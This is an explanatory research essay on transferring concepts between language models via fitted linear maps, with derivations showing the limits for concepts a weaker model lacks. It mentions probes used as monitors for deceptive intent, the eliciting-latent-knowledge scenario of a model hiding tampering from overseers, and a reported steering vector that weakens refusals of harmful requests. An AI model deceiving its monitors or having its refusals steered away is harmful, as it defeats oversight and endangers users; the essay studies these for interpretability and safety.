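# Why transferring concepts between AI models fails for concepts the weaker model lacks

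## How a concept is transferred from one model to another

Concept transfer is a technique in interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies how neural networks work internally. A researcher finds the internal pattern for a concept, such as flattery or the French language, in one language model, then uses a fitted mathematical function, called the map, to find the matching pattern in a second model. The first model, in which the researcher labels the concept, is called the weak model, and the second, more capable one is called the strong model. Researchers have transferred concepts this way between models of different sizes and from different companies, mostly to save labour and computing. Some people in AI safety also hope to use it to keep track of human concepts inside systems that humans can no longer check directly. The method may have an inherent limit, because the map is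 derived only from what the two models have in common.

### Activations and concept directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for every token. This vector is the activation $h$. An activation has 2,304 entries in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and 3,584 in the larger Gemma-2-9B. Every layer adds its output to the vector it receives, and researchers call the running total the residual stream.

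A single entry of $h$ seldom has a clear meaning. Much of the field instead relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. The more strongly the concept is present, the further the activations lie along that direction. For example, in *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), Anthropic researchers listed 171 emotion words and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories in which characters feel each emotion. They then fed the stories back through the model, recorded the activations, and called the pattern characteristic of each word its "emotion vector". However, in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) consider it unlikely that every feature is a direction, and they cite work that found naturally occurring features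 that are not.

Researchers use concept directions to read a model and to change it. For reading they use a probe, a simple classifier that turns an activation into a score,

$$s = w^\top h ,$$

where $w$ is a list of weights as long as $h$. If $h = (2, -1, 0.5)$ and $w = (1, 0, 2)$, the score is 3. The researcher collects texts with and without the concept and chooses $w$ so that the first group scores high and the second low.

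For changing a model they use a steering vector. The usual recipe averages the activations over texts that show the concept, averages them again over texts that do not, and subtracts:

$$v = \mu_1 - \mu_0 , \qquad h' = h + \alpha v .$$

Adding $v$ to the activation with strength $\alpha$ while the model is writing pushes the output towards the concept. The method in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) needs only one pair of prompts, such as "love" and "hate". *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) uses the difference of means instead, which became the common form. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* applies the same idea to character traits such as sycophancy. It subtracts the activity during responses without the trait from the activity during responses with it, then checks the result by injecting the vector and observing the change in the model's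 behaviour. This check matters because steering vectors are effective on average, but their effects vary from sample to sample and are unreliable for many behaviours, according to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026).

The best probe and the best steering vector for a concept are generally different directions. A good probe gives less weight to directions along which texts vary for unrelated reasons. In the textbook case, its weights are $w \propto \Sigma^{-1} v$, where $\Sigma$ measures the spread of activations within each class and $v$ is the steering vector, the difference between the class means with no adjustment for spread. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared the two in three models from different companies. For truthfulness, steering along the best probe shifted the models' preference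 for true answers only 21 to 64% as much as steering along the difference of means, at equal disturbance to unrelated text.

Probes and steering vectors both start from labelled examples. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds directions without them. It is a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary:

$$f = \sigma(W_e h + b_e), \qquad h \approx f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + \dots + f_m d_m + b_d .$$

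The vectors $d_i$ are the dictionary entries, or features, and the number $f_i$ is how strongly feature $i$ is active. For any given token, nearly all of these numbers are zero. One feature might be active on the last comma of a list, another on mentions of food. A published SAE for Gemma-2-2B has 16,384 features for activations with 2,304 dimensions. A person still has to look at the texts that activate a feature to work out what it stands for.

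### Fitting the map

None of these objects works in another model as it stands. The activations of two models usually differ in length, and even when the lengths match, the hundredth entry in one is unrelated to the hundredth entry in the other. The researcher therefore needs a map from one model's activations to the other's, and fits it on pairs of activations recorded by running the same texts through both models. These texts, the fitting data, are usually ordinary prose and carry no concept labels. Chen and colleagues used 180,000 samples from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, used ten million tokens of The Pile, another large text collection, and added chat transcripts for models trained to hold conversations. Models of one family generally share a tokenizer, the component that splits text into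 tokens, so their activations can be matched token by token. Sadeghi and Becker worked across families and compared activations only at the last token of each text. They fitted each map on 12,800 texts, made by using each of 6,400 Wikipedia sentences once in full and once cut in half.

The researcher also has to choose a layer in each model, since the layers of a 12-layer model and a 48-layer model have no natural pairing. Bello and colleagues matched layers by relative depth. Chen and colleagues chose a layer in the small model, then picked the layer in the large model whose activations correlated best with that layer's. This paired layer 6 of GPT-2 small with layer 10 of GPT-2 medium, and layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B with layer 33 of Gemma-2-9B.

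What remains is a regression. Write $h_W(x)$ and $h_S(x)$ for the activations of the weak and the strong model on the same text $x$. The researcher looks for a matrix $M$ and an offset $b$ such that

$$h_S(x) \approx M\,h_W(x) + b ,$$

and chooses them to make the total squared error over the fitting data as small as possible:

$$\min_{M,\,b} \; \sum_x \big\| h_S(x) - M\,h_W(x) - b \big\|^2 .$$

A function that multiplies by a matrix and adds an offset is called affine. For the two Gemma models, the matrix has about 8.3 million entries. Sadeghi and Becker add a penalty on large entries (ridge regression) and choose its strength using 3,200 texts that they held back from the fit. Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, fit the matrix without running any texts through the models. They use least squares on the vectors that each model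 stores for 100,000 tokens of the shared vocabulary, and then apply the matrix to steering vectors from the middle layers.

Researchers often call such a map a stitch. The name comes from model stitching, an older experiment in which the first layers of one network feed into the last layers of another through a simple fitted connection. If the combined network still works, the two networks presumably encode information in similar ways.

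### Up through one map, down through another

A steering vector from the weak model goes up. It is a difference between two activations, so the offset cancels when both pass through the map:

$$(M h_1 + b) - (M h_0 + b) = M (h_1 - h_0) .$$

The vector to add in the strong model is therefore $Mv$. The researcher usually rescales it and chooses a new strength, because activations in different models can differ in size by a factor of thousands. Bello and colleagues include an offset, writing the mapped vector as $Mv + b$, while Chen and colleagues and Sadeghi and Becker leave $b$ out, as the algebra suggests. In one example, Bello and colleagues took a vector for mentions of dogs from Gemma-2-2B, mapped it, and added it in Gemma-2-9B. Without steering, the larger model completed a half-finished sentence with a remark about a new religion, but with the vector added it wrote "you're a dog-catcher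 in this neighborhood!" and went on to fleas and dog training.

A probe works the other way round. It expects activations of the weak model, so the researcher fits a second map in the reverse direction, $h_W \approx N h_S + c$, sends the strong model's activation down through it, and applies the old weights to the result:

$$w^\top (N h_S + c) = (N^\top w)^\top h_S + w^\top c .$$

The right-hand side is a new probe, with weights $N^\top w$, applied directly to the strong model. The last term shifts every score by the same amount, so it doesn't change their order. Transferring an SAE requires both maps. Chen and colleagues map the strong model's activation into the weak model's space, reconstruct it with the weak model's SAE, and map the result back. Since both maps are affine, these three steps combine into a single new SAE for the strong model.

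The same map does not work for both steering vectors and probes. If an entry of the activation is larger in the strong model, a steering vector has to grow in that entry, while a probe's weight on it has to shrink to compensate. Suppose the strong model's activation is a copy of the weak model's with the first entry multiplied by ten, so that $(x, y)$ becomes $(10x, y)$. A probe with weights $(1, 1)$ computes $x + y$ in the weak model. To compute the same quantity in the strong model, it needs weights $(0.1, 1)$. Mapping the strong model's activation down to the weak model and applying the original probe there is equivalent to using these weights. Mapping the probe up as if it were a steering vector would instead give weights $(10, 1)$, and the probe would compute $100x + y$, which barely depends on $y$.

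In real models, the downward map is not the inverse of the upward one. A matrix between spaces of different dimension has no inverse, and two regressions fitted in opposite directions on imperfectly related data do not undo each other. Chen and colleagues train their two maps together and penalise them for failing to undo each other, while Sadeghi and Becker fit each map separately. The two maps are exact inverses only in special cases, such as when they only rotate the space.

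### Reasons to start in a small model

One reason to transfer a concept is to save computation. Chen and colleagues estimate that training an SAE on Pythia-160M, a model of 160 million parameters, takes about $1.2 \times 10^{17}$ arithmetic operations once the activations are stored, while fitting a map takes about $1.4 \times 10^{15}$, a little over one per cent of that. Some interpretability tools take so much computation to build that a researcher would want to build them only once, on a small model. In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) trained a pair of networks that describe an activation in words and rebuild it from the description, using some 900,000 text positions and a Qwen3 model of 1.7 billion parameters. By editing the descriptions, Vitenko obtained a vector that makes a reasoning model re-check its work less often, then used fitted affine maps to transfer it to Qwen3 models of up to 235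 billion parameters.

Demand for concept transfer also comes from companies that run probes as safety monitors. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), researchers first used probes to find out what information a simple classifier could read from a network, and later to flag high-stakes conversations and deceptive intent. A probe takes little compute to run because it reuses activations that the model computes anyway. But *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) describes developers training a probe once for each model, task and numerical precision, so every new model needs new probes. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) tries to avoid this retraining by describing activations relative to a set of anchors, and tests whether the resulting probes carry over to a new model and a new dataset at once.

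The other reason, which matters more for AI safety, is that labels are not always reliable. A person can judge whether a text is a detective story or whether a review is friendly, and can check what a small model does with such texts, but labels for a very capable model may be scarce or wrong. The Alignment Research Center's report *Eliciting latent knowledge* describes a model that predicts what a security camera will show. The model may have the information that someone has tampered with the camera, while the picture looks normal to the people watching. Those people would label the scene as safe, and a probe trained on their labels could detect scenes that look safe, whether or not they are. If a researcher could establish the concept in a model where the labels are reliable and then transfer it to the strong model, the strong model would need no labels.

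### The detective-story problem

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth turned this hope into a puzzle in a forum post titled *Toy Problem*, subtitled "Detective Story Alignment". Someone trains a simple topic model, a statistical method that groups texts by the words they use, on a collection of books and notices that one of its topics corresponds to detective stories. The task is to use that topic to make GPT, a far better model of text, write detective stories. Wentworth makes this hard by requiring that the simple model's precision not limit the final system's notion of a detective story.

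Wentworth pictures the world's books as points that form clusters. The simple topic model approximates the detective-story cluster with an ellipse, while GPT presumably represents the cluster's true outline much more accurately. The topic model should therefore indicate which cluster is meant, and GPT should supply its shape. Letting GPT write at random and keeping whatever the topic model accepts fails the condition, because it keeps every non-detective story that happens to fall inside the ellipse. GPT may have no single internal variable for the cluster, but Wentworth argues that it should contain something roughly equivalent, since the cluster is a real pattern in the data and GPT matches the data well.

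Detective stories stand in for human values, which are harder to define. Wentworth wants a system that starts with a good-enough version of a concept and improves it as its model of the world improves, until it converges on the real concept. He deliberately doesn't give a full mathematical statement of the problem, because finding the right one is arguably the hard part.

One reader proposed looking inside the complex model for the cluster that overlaps most with the simple model's. The reply was that measuring overlap requires a common space, and that a more complex model probably uses different features and a different notion of distance. To connect the two spaces, a later commenter suggested fitting a linear map from layer 3 of the 12 layers of GPT-2 small to layer 12 of the 48 layers of GPT-2 XL, then taking a "detective story vector" in the small model and passing it through the map.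 The commenter was concerned about deception, since a vector extracted from a powerful model in the ordinary way might not do what the researcher wants. If the vector produced more detective stories in the small model and its translation did so in the large one, the commenter would take that as good evidence that the large model had really been steered, because nobody had tuned the vector or the map to produce that result. The commenter doubted that GPT-2 small was capable enough for the experiment and suggested starting from GPT-2 XL instead. The transfer experiments of 2025 follow much the same plan, and their success varies by concept.

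It is less clear whether the proposal satisfies Wentworth's condition. The strong model's layers turn the added vector into text, so the strong model's finer knowledge of the genre can shape the story. But the vector's direction depends on averages over the weak model's activations and on where the map sends them.

The commenter also says that the translation should work insofar as the weak model has a "detective" direction. Sadeghi and Becker state a more general requirement. They fit their maps without the concept texts, so a transferred direction can work only to the extent that both models encode the concept, along directions that the map matches up. Dogs, French and friendly reviews are plausibly shared concepts, which both models represent. A more capable model may also have strong-only concepts, which the weak model does not represent at all. Subtracting one average from another always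 yields a vector, and the map can be applied to any vector, so obtaining a transferred vector does not show that the weak model has the concept.

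## Why the map cannot point to a concept the weaker model lacks

The map is a regression of the strong model's activations on the weak model's. If something varies in the strong model but is uncorrelated with the weak model's activations, it has no effect on the fitted matrix. A few lines of algebra show this, and they also cover the more common case in which the weak model lacks a concept but represents something correlated with it.

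### What least squares leaves out

Subtract from every activation its average over the fitting data, so that the offset $b$ disappears. Write $E$ for an average over the fitting data, $C_{WW} = E[h_W h_W^\top]$ for the covariance matrix of the weak model's activations, and $C_{SW} = E[h_S h_W^\top]$ for the cross-covariance, which records how each entry of the strong activation varies with each entry of the weak one. The squared error is smallest where its derivative with respect to $M$ is zero:

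$$E\big[(h_S - M h_W)\,h_W^\top\big] = 0 , \qquad \text{so} \qquad M = C_{SW}\,C_{WW}^{-1} .$$

The first equation means that the residual $h_S - M h_W$ is uncorrelated with every entry of the weak model's activation. The second means that the strong model's activations affect the map only through the cross-covariance.

Now suppose the strong activation is a sum of shared concepts and one strong-only concept:

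$$h_S = B z + q\,u .$$

Here $z$ lists the strengths of the shared concepts on a given text, the columns of $B$ are their directions in the strong model, $q$ is the strength of the strong-only concept, and $u$ is its direction. Regressing $q$ on the weak activations splits it into a part that they predict and a remainder $e$ that is uncorrelated with them:

$$q = \beta^\top h_W + e , \qquad E[e\,h_W] = 0 .$$

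Putting both expressions into the formula for $M$ gives

$$M = B\,E[z h_W^\top]\,C_{WW}^{-1} \;+\; u\,\beta^\top \;+\; u\,\underbrace{E[e\,h_W^\top]}_{0}\,C_{WW}^{-1} .$$

Doubling the remainder $e$, or replacing it with any other quantity uncorrelated with the weak model's activations, would not change the fitted map. If $\beta$ is also zero, the map does not depend on the direction $u$ either. Two strong models that differ only in the concept's direction would then have the same map, so the map cannot show which direction is right. The direction does appear in the residual, which equals $e\,u$ if the weak activations predict the shared concepts perfectly. But nothing in the residual identifies it as the concept's direction, and in a real model it is mixed with every other strong-only concept and with the errors of the fit.

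In this derivation, a model lacks a concept to the extent that the concept cannot be predicted linearly from the model's activations. This is a matter of degree, measured by the share of the variance of $q$ that $e$ accounts for. Whether the weak model uses the information makes no difference. *Model Alignment Search* (2025) shows that a stitch can use directions that have no effect on the source model's behaviour. A concept may therefore be present in the weak model's activations, where the map can transfer it, even if it has no effect on what the model does.

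The result holds under most changes to the fitting method. A ridge penalty replaces $C_{WW}^{-1}$ with $(C_{WW} + \lambda I)^{-1}$ but leaves the cross-covariance unchanged. As a control, Sadeghi and Becker also tried a map that only rotates or reflects, built from the cross-covariance alone. The inversion penalty of Chen and colleagues is the exception. One of its terms maps the strong activation down and back up and compares the result with the original, so it depends on the strong model's own variance and can pull $u$ into the upward map. This could happen if the weak model's space has a direction that its activations hardly use. The downward map could write $e$ into that direction and the upward map could read it out. But a vector computed from the weak model's own activations would have almost no component along that direction.

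Real fits use a finite number of texts, so $e$ will correlate slightly with the weak activations by chance. For $n$ independent texts, these correlations are typically around $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.009 for the 12,800 texts that Sadeghi and Becker used. They add up over thousands of entries. A plain regression with 4,000 inputs would explain about 31% of the variance of pure noise on those 12,800 texts and none of it on new ones, which is why the penalty and the held-out texts matter.

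### The width of the map and the missing label

The size of the matrix sets a more visible limit. The map from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B takes in 2,304 numbers, so its outputs lie in a subspace of at most 2,304 dimensions. No transferred steering vector can reach the other 1,280 of the larger model's 3,584 dimensions. Chen and colleagues use the same bound to explain why their transferred SAEs were mediocre. The number of dimensions a map can reach, called its rank, also cannot exceed the number of activation pairs used to fit it.

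The rank limit alone would not stop the map from roughly pointing to a strong-only concept. Models seem to represent more concepts than their activations have dimensions, by letting the concepts' directions overlap. A random direction in 3,584 dimensions has on average 64% of its squared length inside any given subspace of 2,304 dimensions, so some vector in that subspace has a cosine of about 0.80 with it. Researchers could also get around the limit by using more than one layer of the small model, since two layers of Gemma-2-2B already supply 4,608 numbers, more than the 3,584 dimensions of the large model. In an appendix, Bello and colleagues propose predicting one layer of the large model from all layers of the small one, but they have not trained such a map because of the resources it would require.

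Suppose, then, that the two models are equally wide and that $M$ has an inverse. Some vector in the weak model's space, $M^{-1}u$, now maps exactly onto the strong-only concept. A researcher who doesn't yet know $u$ cannot compute it from this formula, and the weak model's activations don't reveal it either. If a fraction $\pi$ of the labelled texts have the concept ($q = 1$) and the rest do not ($q = 0$), the usual difference of averages is

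$$\mu_1 - \mu_0 = \frac{E[h_W\,(q - \pi)]}{\pi(1-\pi)} ,$$

which is zero when the concept is uncorrelated with the weak activations. In a finite sample it will be a short random vector instead of zero. The usual rescaling after the map then conceals how short it was.

When the two models have equal width, a map that only rotates pairs every direction in the strong model, including $u$, with one in the weak model. But if the cross-covariance is zero along $u$, the data give no reason to pair $u$ with any particular direction, and the pairing depends on noise or on the numerical routine.

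Using the formula for $\mu_1 - \mu_0$ also requires someone to label texts for the strong-only concept. The labels don't depend on the model, so anyone who had them could run the same texts through the strong model and take the difference of averages there, without a map.

### A correlated concept gives a proxy

Complete absence of correlation is rare in language. A weak model that cannot tell whether a mathematical argument is sound may well represent how polished it looks, and polished arguments are sound more often than sloppy ones. Let $z_1$ be polish, $z_2$ length and $q$ soundness. The weak model's activation is $(z_1, z_2)$ and the strong model's is $(z_1, z_2, q)$. All three quantities have mean 0 and variance 1, polish and length are uncorrelated, and soundness has a correlation of 0.6 with polish and none with length. Then $C_{WW}$ is the identity matrix, and

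$$M = C_{SW} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 0.6 & 0 \end{pmatrix} , \qquad M\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \\ 0.6 \end{pmatrix} .$$

The map sends the weak model's polish vector to a vector in the strong model that also contains some soundness. This vector's length is $\sqrt{1.36} \approx 1.17$, so its cosine with the soundness direction $(0, 0, 1)$ is $0.6/1.17 \approx 0.51$. Adding it to the strong model's activations raises soundness by 0.6 for every unit of polish. The map predicts soundness as $0.6\,z_1$, which explains 36% of the variance in soundness. The other 64% comes from $e$, which the map has no information about.

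Someone who used polish to detect soundness would often be wrong. If the variables are Gaussian, $z_1$ and $q$ have opposite signs with probability $\arccos(0.6)/\pi$, which is 29.5%. These are the polished arguments that are unsound and the rough ones that are sound. The error falls slowly as the correlation rises:

| Correlation of $q$ with $z_1$ | Cosine of the mapped vector with $u$ | Variance of $q$ explained | Wrong sign |
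|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 0.29 | 9% | 40.3% |
| 0.6 | 0.51 | 36% | 29.5% |
| 0.9 | 0.67 | 81% | 14.4% |
| 0.99 | 0.70 | 98% | 4.5% |

The cosine cannot exceed 0.71 because the mapped vector always keeps the direction of polish. For the same reason, the cosine is a poor measure of the proxy's quality at the top of the range.

Even perfect labels for soundness do not help. Suppose the researcher averages the weak model's activations over sound arguments and subtracts the average over unsound ones. Sound arguments are more polished on average but the same length, so the difference points along $(1, 0)$, the same direction the researcher would have got by labelling polish.

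The proxy can also look like a successful transfer when a researcher compares it with a soundness vector computed directly in the strong model, as a difference of averages. That vector points along $(0.6, 0, 1)$, because sound arguments are also more polished there. Its cosine with the transferred vector is $1.2/1.36 \approx 0.88$, although the map misses most of the variance in soundness. The two vectors are similar because polish and soundness are correlated in these texts. In texts where they are not, such as arguments written to persuade a careless reader, polish could be useless as a sign of soundness or even be a sign of unsoundness.

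In *The Master Key Hypothesis*, Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report an apparent counterexample, in which a vector from a weaker model seemed to give a stronger one an ability beyond what its own post-training had achieved. They took the difference in activations between Qwen3-4B-Base and its post-trained version, carried it into Qwen3-14B-Base with a linear map, and added it at every layer. Accuracy on AGIEval's mathematics questions rose from 61.1% to 71.3%, compared with 67.8% for the post-trained 14B model.

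Balasubramanian and colleagues' explanation is compatible with the algebra. They distinguish latent capabilities, which steering or prompting can bring out, from absent ones, which a model can acquire only through training. Whether a transfer succeeded depended on what the model had learned in pre-training, and the added vector made the model favour lines of reasoning that were already likely to succeed. Both models presumably represent something like working through a problem step by step. The 4B model supplied a direction for that, and the 14B model then did the mathematics using its own greater ability. This is close to what Wentworth hoped for in the detective-story puzzle, and it shows that a shared concept can trigger abilities the weak model lacks. But the vector came from a contrast that the 4B model represents, and no one used it to find a concept that only the 14B model has.

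### Probes sent down

The downward map, which carries probes, has the least-squares solution $N = C_{SW}^\top C_{SS}^{-1}$, where $C_{SS}$ is the covariance matrix of the strong activations. A weak-model probe with weights $w$ becomes the strong-model probe

$$p = N^\top w = C_{SS}^{-1}\,C_{SW}\,w .$$

The product $C_{SW}\,w$ is the covariance between the strong activation and the weak model's score, $w^\top h_W$. The transferred probe is therefore the best linear predictor of the weak model's score from the strong model's activations. At best it reproduces that score exactly, including the weak model's mistakes.

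In the example, the weak activation is the first two entries of the strong one, so $N$ keeps those entries and drops the third. The polish probe $(1, 0)$ becomes $(1, 0, 0)$, which gives no weight to soundness. The steering vector, by contrast, gained 0.6 of the soundness direction when it was mapped to the strong model. When the probe is used to detect soundness, it has the wrong sign in 29.5% of cases, the same as in the weak model.

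The same holds more generally under three assumptions. First, the strong activation contains no noise beyond the concepts in it. Second, the directions of all these concepts, including $u$, are linearly independent, although they may overlap. Third, the weak model's score is a weighted sum of shared concepts, possibly with noise that is uncorrelated with the strong activations. Because the directions are independent, a linear probe on the strong model can recover each concept's value exactly. Some probe therefore computes the weighted sum without error, and the regression recovers this probe. If $q$ had any weight in its score, the remainder $e$ would add an error, so $p^\top u = 0$. Changing the strong-only concept while holding the shared ones fixed therefore doesn't change the score.

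Real activations violate these assumptions, and the transferred probe can then give weight to a strong-only concept. If noise of variance 1 is added to the strong model's polish entry, the best prediction of polish uses a weight of about 0.39 on that entry and 0.37 on soundness. The probe still estimates polish, but it uses soundness as additional evidence. Overlapping directions have a similar effect even when the concepts are unrelated. Suppose a shared concept and a strong-only one are uncorrelated and equally variable, their directions have a cosine of 0.4, and every entry has noise with the same variance as the concepts. The transferred probe then responds to the strong-only concept 22% as strongly as to the shared one. So a response to a strong-only concept doesn't show that the probe detects it.

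Within one model, Sadeghi and Becker distinguish a probe's weights, or filter, from its activation pattern, which describes how activations vary with the score. Multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix gives the pattern. For the transferred probe, the pattern is $C_{SS}\,p = C_{SW}\,w$, and $e$ contributes nothing to that product. In the noisy version of the polish example, the pattern is $(1, 0, 0.6)$, the same vector that the upward map produced. In the example with overlapping directions, the pattern is exactly the direction of the shared concept.

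Vitenko's results are consistent with this explanation. The describing and rebuilding networks trained on the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model could read activations from the 8- and 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 models after a linear map converted them to the small model's space. The rebuilt activations kept 33 to 39% of the original variance, compared with 63% on the small model itself, and the descriptions contained only a small signal specific to the larger model. It is hard to say how much of the loss comes from concepts the small model lacks, since an imperfect map or description would also lower these numbers.

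### The case for a universal space

Bello and colleagues give the most explicit theoretical reason to expect a linear map between models of different sizes. They suppose that there is one universal set of features, which all models trained on similar data learn, and that each model stores a compressed version of it. Let $g(x)$ be the full universal representation of a text, with $D$ dimensions, where $D$ is larger than the width of either model. Leaving out offsets, the two activations are

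$$h_W = P_W^\top\,g(x) , \qquad h_S = P_S^\top\,g(x) ,$$

where the matrices $P_W$ and $P_S$ describe how each model compresses the universal space. They conclude that

$$h_S = M h_W , \qquad M = P_S^\top \big(P_W^\top\big)^{+} .$$

The plus sign denotes the pseudo-inverse, the nearest equivalent of an inverse for a matrix that has none. The formula lifts the weak model's activation into the universal space, then compresses it as the strong model would.

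The same $g(x)$ appears in both equations because the derivation assumes that the models use "the same features with the same strength" on every text. This assumption excludes strong-only concepts, which are features that are active in the strong model and inactive in the weak one, so the framework can explain only why shared concepts might transfer.

The derivation also has a gap even when the assumption holds. Since $D$ is larger than the weak model's width $d_W$, compression discards at least $D - d_W$ dimensions, and the pseudo-inverse fills them with zeros. The formula for $h_S$ is then correct only if the strong model doesn't use what the weak model discarded. In the soundness example, suppose the universal space contains polish, length, soundness and other features that neither model keeps. The weak model keeps polish and length, and the strong model keeps those two and soundness.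 The formula maps the polish vector to $(1, 0, 0)$, with no soundness component, whereas least squares gives it a soundness component of 0.6 because of the correlation in the texts.

Bello and colleagues present their hypothesis as approximate and deliberately leave several parts of it open, including its limits across model sizes. They say it is unclear whether a model with 100 million parameters could steer one with 70 billion.

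They support the framework by comparing two published SAE dictionaries, one for Gemma-2-2B and one for Gemma-2-9B, each with 16,384 entries. They fitted a matrix that maps the larger model's dictionary to the smaller one's. The remaining error had a norm (the square root of the sum of its squared elements) of about 114, which is small per element and well below the error for random matrices of the same shape, but that comparison depends on the lengths of the vectors. If every dictionary entry has length 1, as is usual for SAEs, the whole dictionary has a norm of $\sqrt{16384} = 128$. A regression with 3,584 inputs and 16,384 rows removes about 22% of the squared norm of unrelated data, so random vectors of length 1 would leave an error of about 113. The fit also pairs the dictionaries' entries by position, although the dictionaries were trained separately and nothing puts their entries in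 the same order. An error of 114 is therefore about what two unrelated dictionaries would give. The steering experiments are better evidence that the two models are linearly related.

Other theorems do not supply the missing guarantee. *All or None* (2024) proves that, under suitable conditions, certain linear properties hold in all or none of the models that assign the same probabilities to the next token. A weak and a strong model assign different probabilities, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) proves for one class of models that even when two models' probability distributions are close by the standard measure, Kullback–Leibler divergence, their representations may not be similar. It also proves that closeness under a different distance does imply similarity up to a linear transformation, and in its tests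 on synthetic data, wider networks had more similar representations. That gives some reason to expect large models to have similar representations, but doesn't guarantee it for a particular pair of models or a particular concept.

### Whether a nonlinear map escapes

Everything so far concerns linear maps. A nonlinear map can recover some concepts that a linear map cannot, because uncorrelated variables can still be dependent. Let the weak activation be $(z_1, z_2)$ again, with independent entries, and let the strong-only concept be their product, $q = z_1 z_2$. The product is uncorrelated with both entries, because $E[z_1^2 z_2] = E[z_1^2]\,E[z_2] = 0$ and the same holds with the entries swapped, so a linear map recovers none of it, while a map that can multiply its inputs recovers it perfectly.

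The objection applies far beyond products. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that a decoder-only transformer, the standard design for language models, almost surely gives different texts different activations at the last token. The proof treats the activation as a smooth function of the model's weights, so for any two texts, the distance between their activations is zero either for all weights or only for a vanishingly small set of them. A single choice of weights that separates the two texts rules out the first case. Random starting weights fall in the small set with probability zero, and gradient descent does not move them into it. In billions of comparisons on six language models, the researchers found no two texts with the same activation.

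If the weak model's activation identifies the text, it also determines everything the strong model computes from that text. So some function $F$ must satisfy $h_S = F(h_W)$ exactly, even for concepts only the strong model has, but $F$ can still be hard to compute. Nikolaou and colleagues describe an algorithm that recovers a text one token at a time by trying candidates, but it needs the activations at every position. Recovery from the last activation alone is possible in principle, and they leave an efficient method to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also assumes that a unique answer exists and says the difficulty is finding it efficiently.

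Even so, we learn little about the weak model from the existence of $F$. One way to compute $F$ is to recover the text from the weak activation and run the strong model on it. The weak model then only stores the text, and any other lossless code would work as well. A flexible map that learns to predict the strong model's activations learns the strong-only concept from those activations, which are its training targets.

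In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) study the related question of whether a network's activations can be matched to the steps of a hypothetical algorithm. They prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, unrestricted maps can match any algorithm to any network that solves the task. In experiments, they also tested networks that fail the task. One task was to complete sentences such as "Kristi gave it to" with the name of the other person in the story. Pythia models with 31 and 70 million parameters fail at this, yet nonlinear maps could still align the algorithm with them. The match was perfect even for untrained models with random weights.

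These are extreme cases, and Sutter and colleagues note that their theorem doesn't guarantee that such a map can be learned from limited data or will work on new inputs. In one of their tasks, a third algorithm stayed at around 50% accuracy with every kind of map. A modest nonlinear map that works on new texts would be more informative. If one multiplication is enough to obtain the concept, the weak model seems to have the ingredients for it. Sutter and colleagues also found that simpler maps were enough as training progressed, and that linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model. But they know of no principled way to decide how much complexity is too much. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) uses only simple stitches, because a powerful enough stitch can learn to turn any representation into any other.

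A perfect $F$ would not solve the labelling problem either. It would output the strong model's activation, which a researcher can get more easily by running the strong model. That vector contains the strong-only concept, but nothing marks which direction represents it.

$F$ also does not turn a steering vector in the weak model into one for the strong-only concept. A nonlinear map sends the same change in the weak activation to different changes in the strong one, depending on the text. In the product example, raising $z_1$ by one unit changes $q$ by $z_2$, which is positive on some texts, negative on others, and zero on average. No single vector in the weak model raises $q$ on all texts. Finding the concept in the output of $F$ would again require texts labelled for it, and the map is unnecessary if those are available.

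## What is lost when features move from small models to larger ones

The algebra shows which concepts a fitted map cannot carry, but not how much a map between two real models loses. Researchers have measured this loss in several ways since 2025. Steering vectors for familiar concepts often keep their effect in a much larger model. Transferring whole activations, or every feature of an SAE, loses far more, and it is hard to tell how much of that loss comes from concepts the smaller model lacks.

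### Steering vectors that keep their effect

Bello and colleagues steered Gemma-2-9B with vectors mapped from Gemma-2-2B. They fitted the map between layer 20 of each model, about three quarters of the way through the smaller model and halfway through the larger. In one test, they steered the larger model with mapped versions of the smaller model's SAE features for capital letters, French and mentions of dogs.

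Bello and colleagues also tested refusals. They computed a vector as the difference between a chat model's average activations on 128 harmless and 128 harmful requests. Steering with this vector makes the model more willing to answer harmful requests. They mapped the vector from the smaller model to the larger one, Gemma-2-9B, and had GPT-4.1 judge whether the larger model's answers were harmless. Over a range of steering strengths, the mapped vector had about the same effect as one computed in Gemma-2-9B. Vectors mapped from the larger model to the smaller also worked. Each average of GPT-4.1's judgments covers only 15 answers.

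The largest test used 13 sets of multiple-choice questions about traits such as narcissism and openness. In each question, one answer shows the trait and the other doesn't. The score is the difference between the model's logits (the raw numbers it turns into probabilities) for the two answers. At each steering strength, Bello and colleagues correlated the scores under the mapped vector with the scores under the larger model's own vector. The mean correlation ranged from 0.73, for short-sighted pursuit of reward, to 0.98, for the belief that no humans are watching. These figures may overstate the agreement, because they compare the scores rather than the changes that steering causes. At zero strength the correlation is 1 for any pair of vectors, and it would also be high for two vectors that hardly affect the scores.

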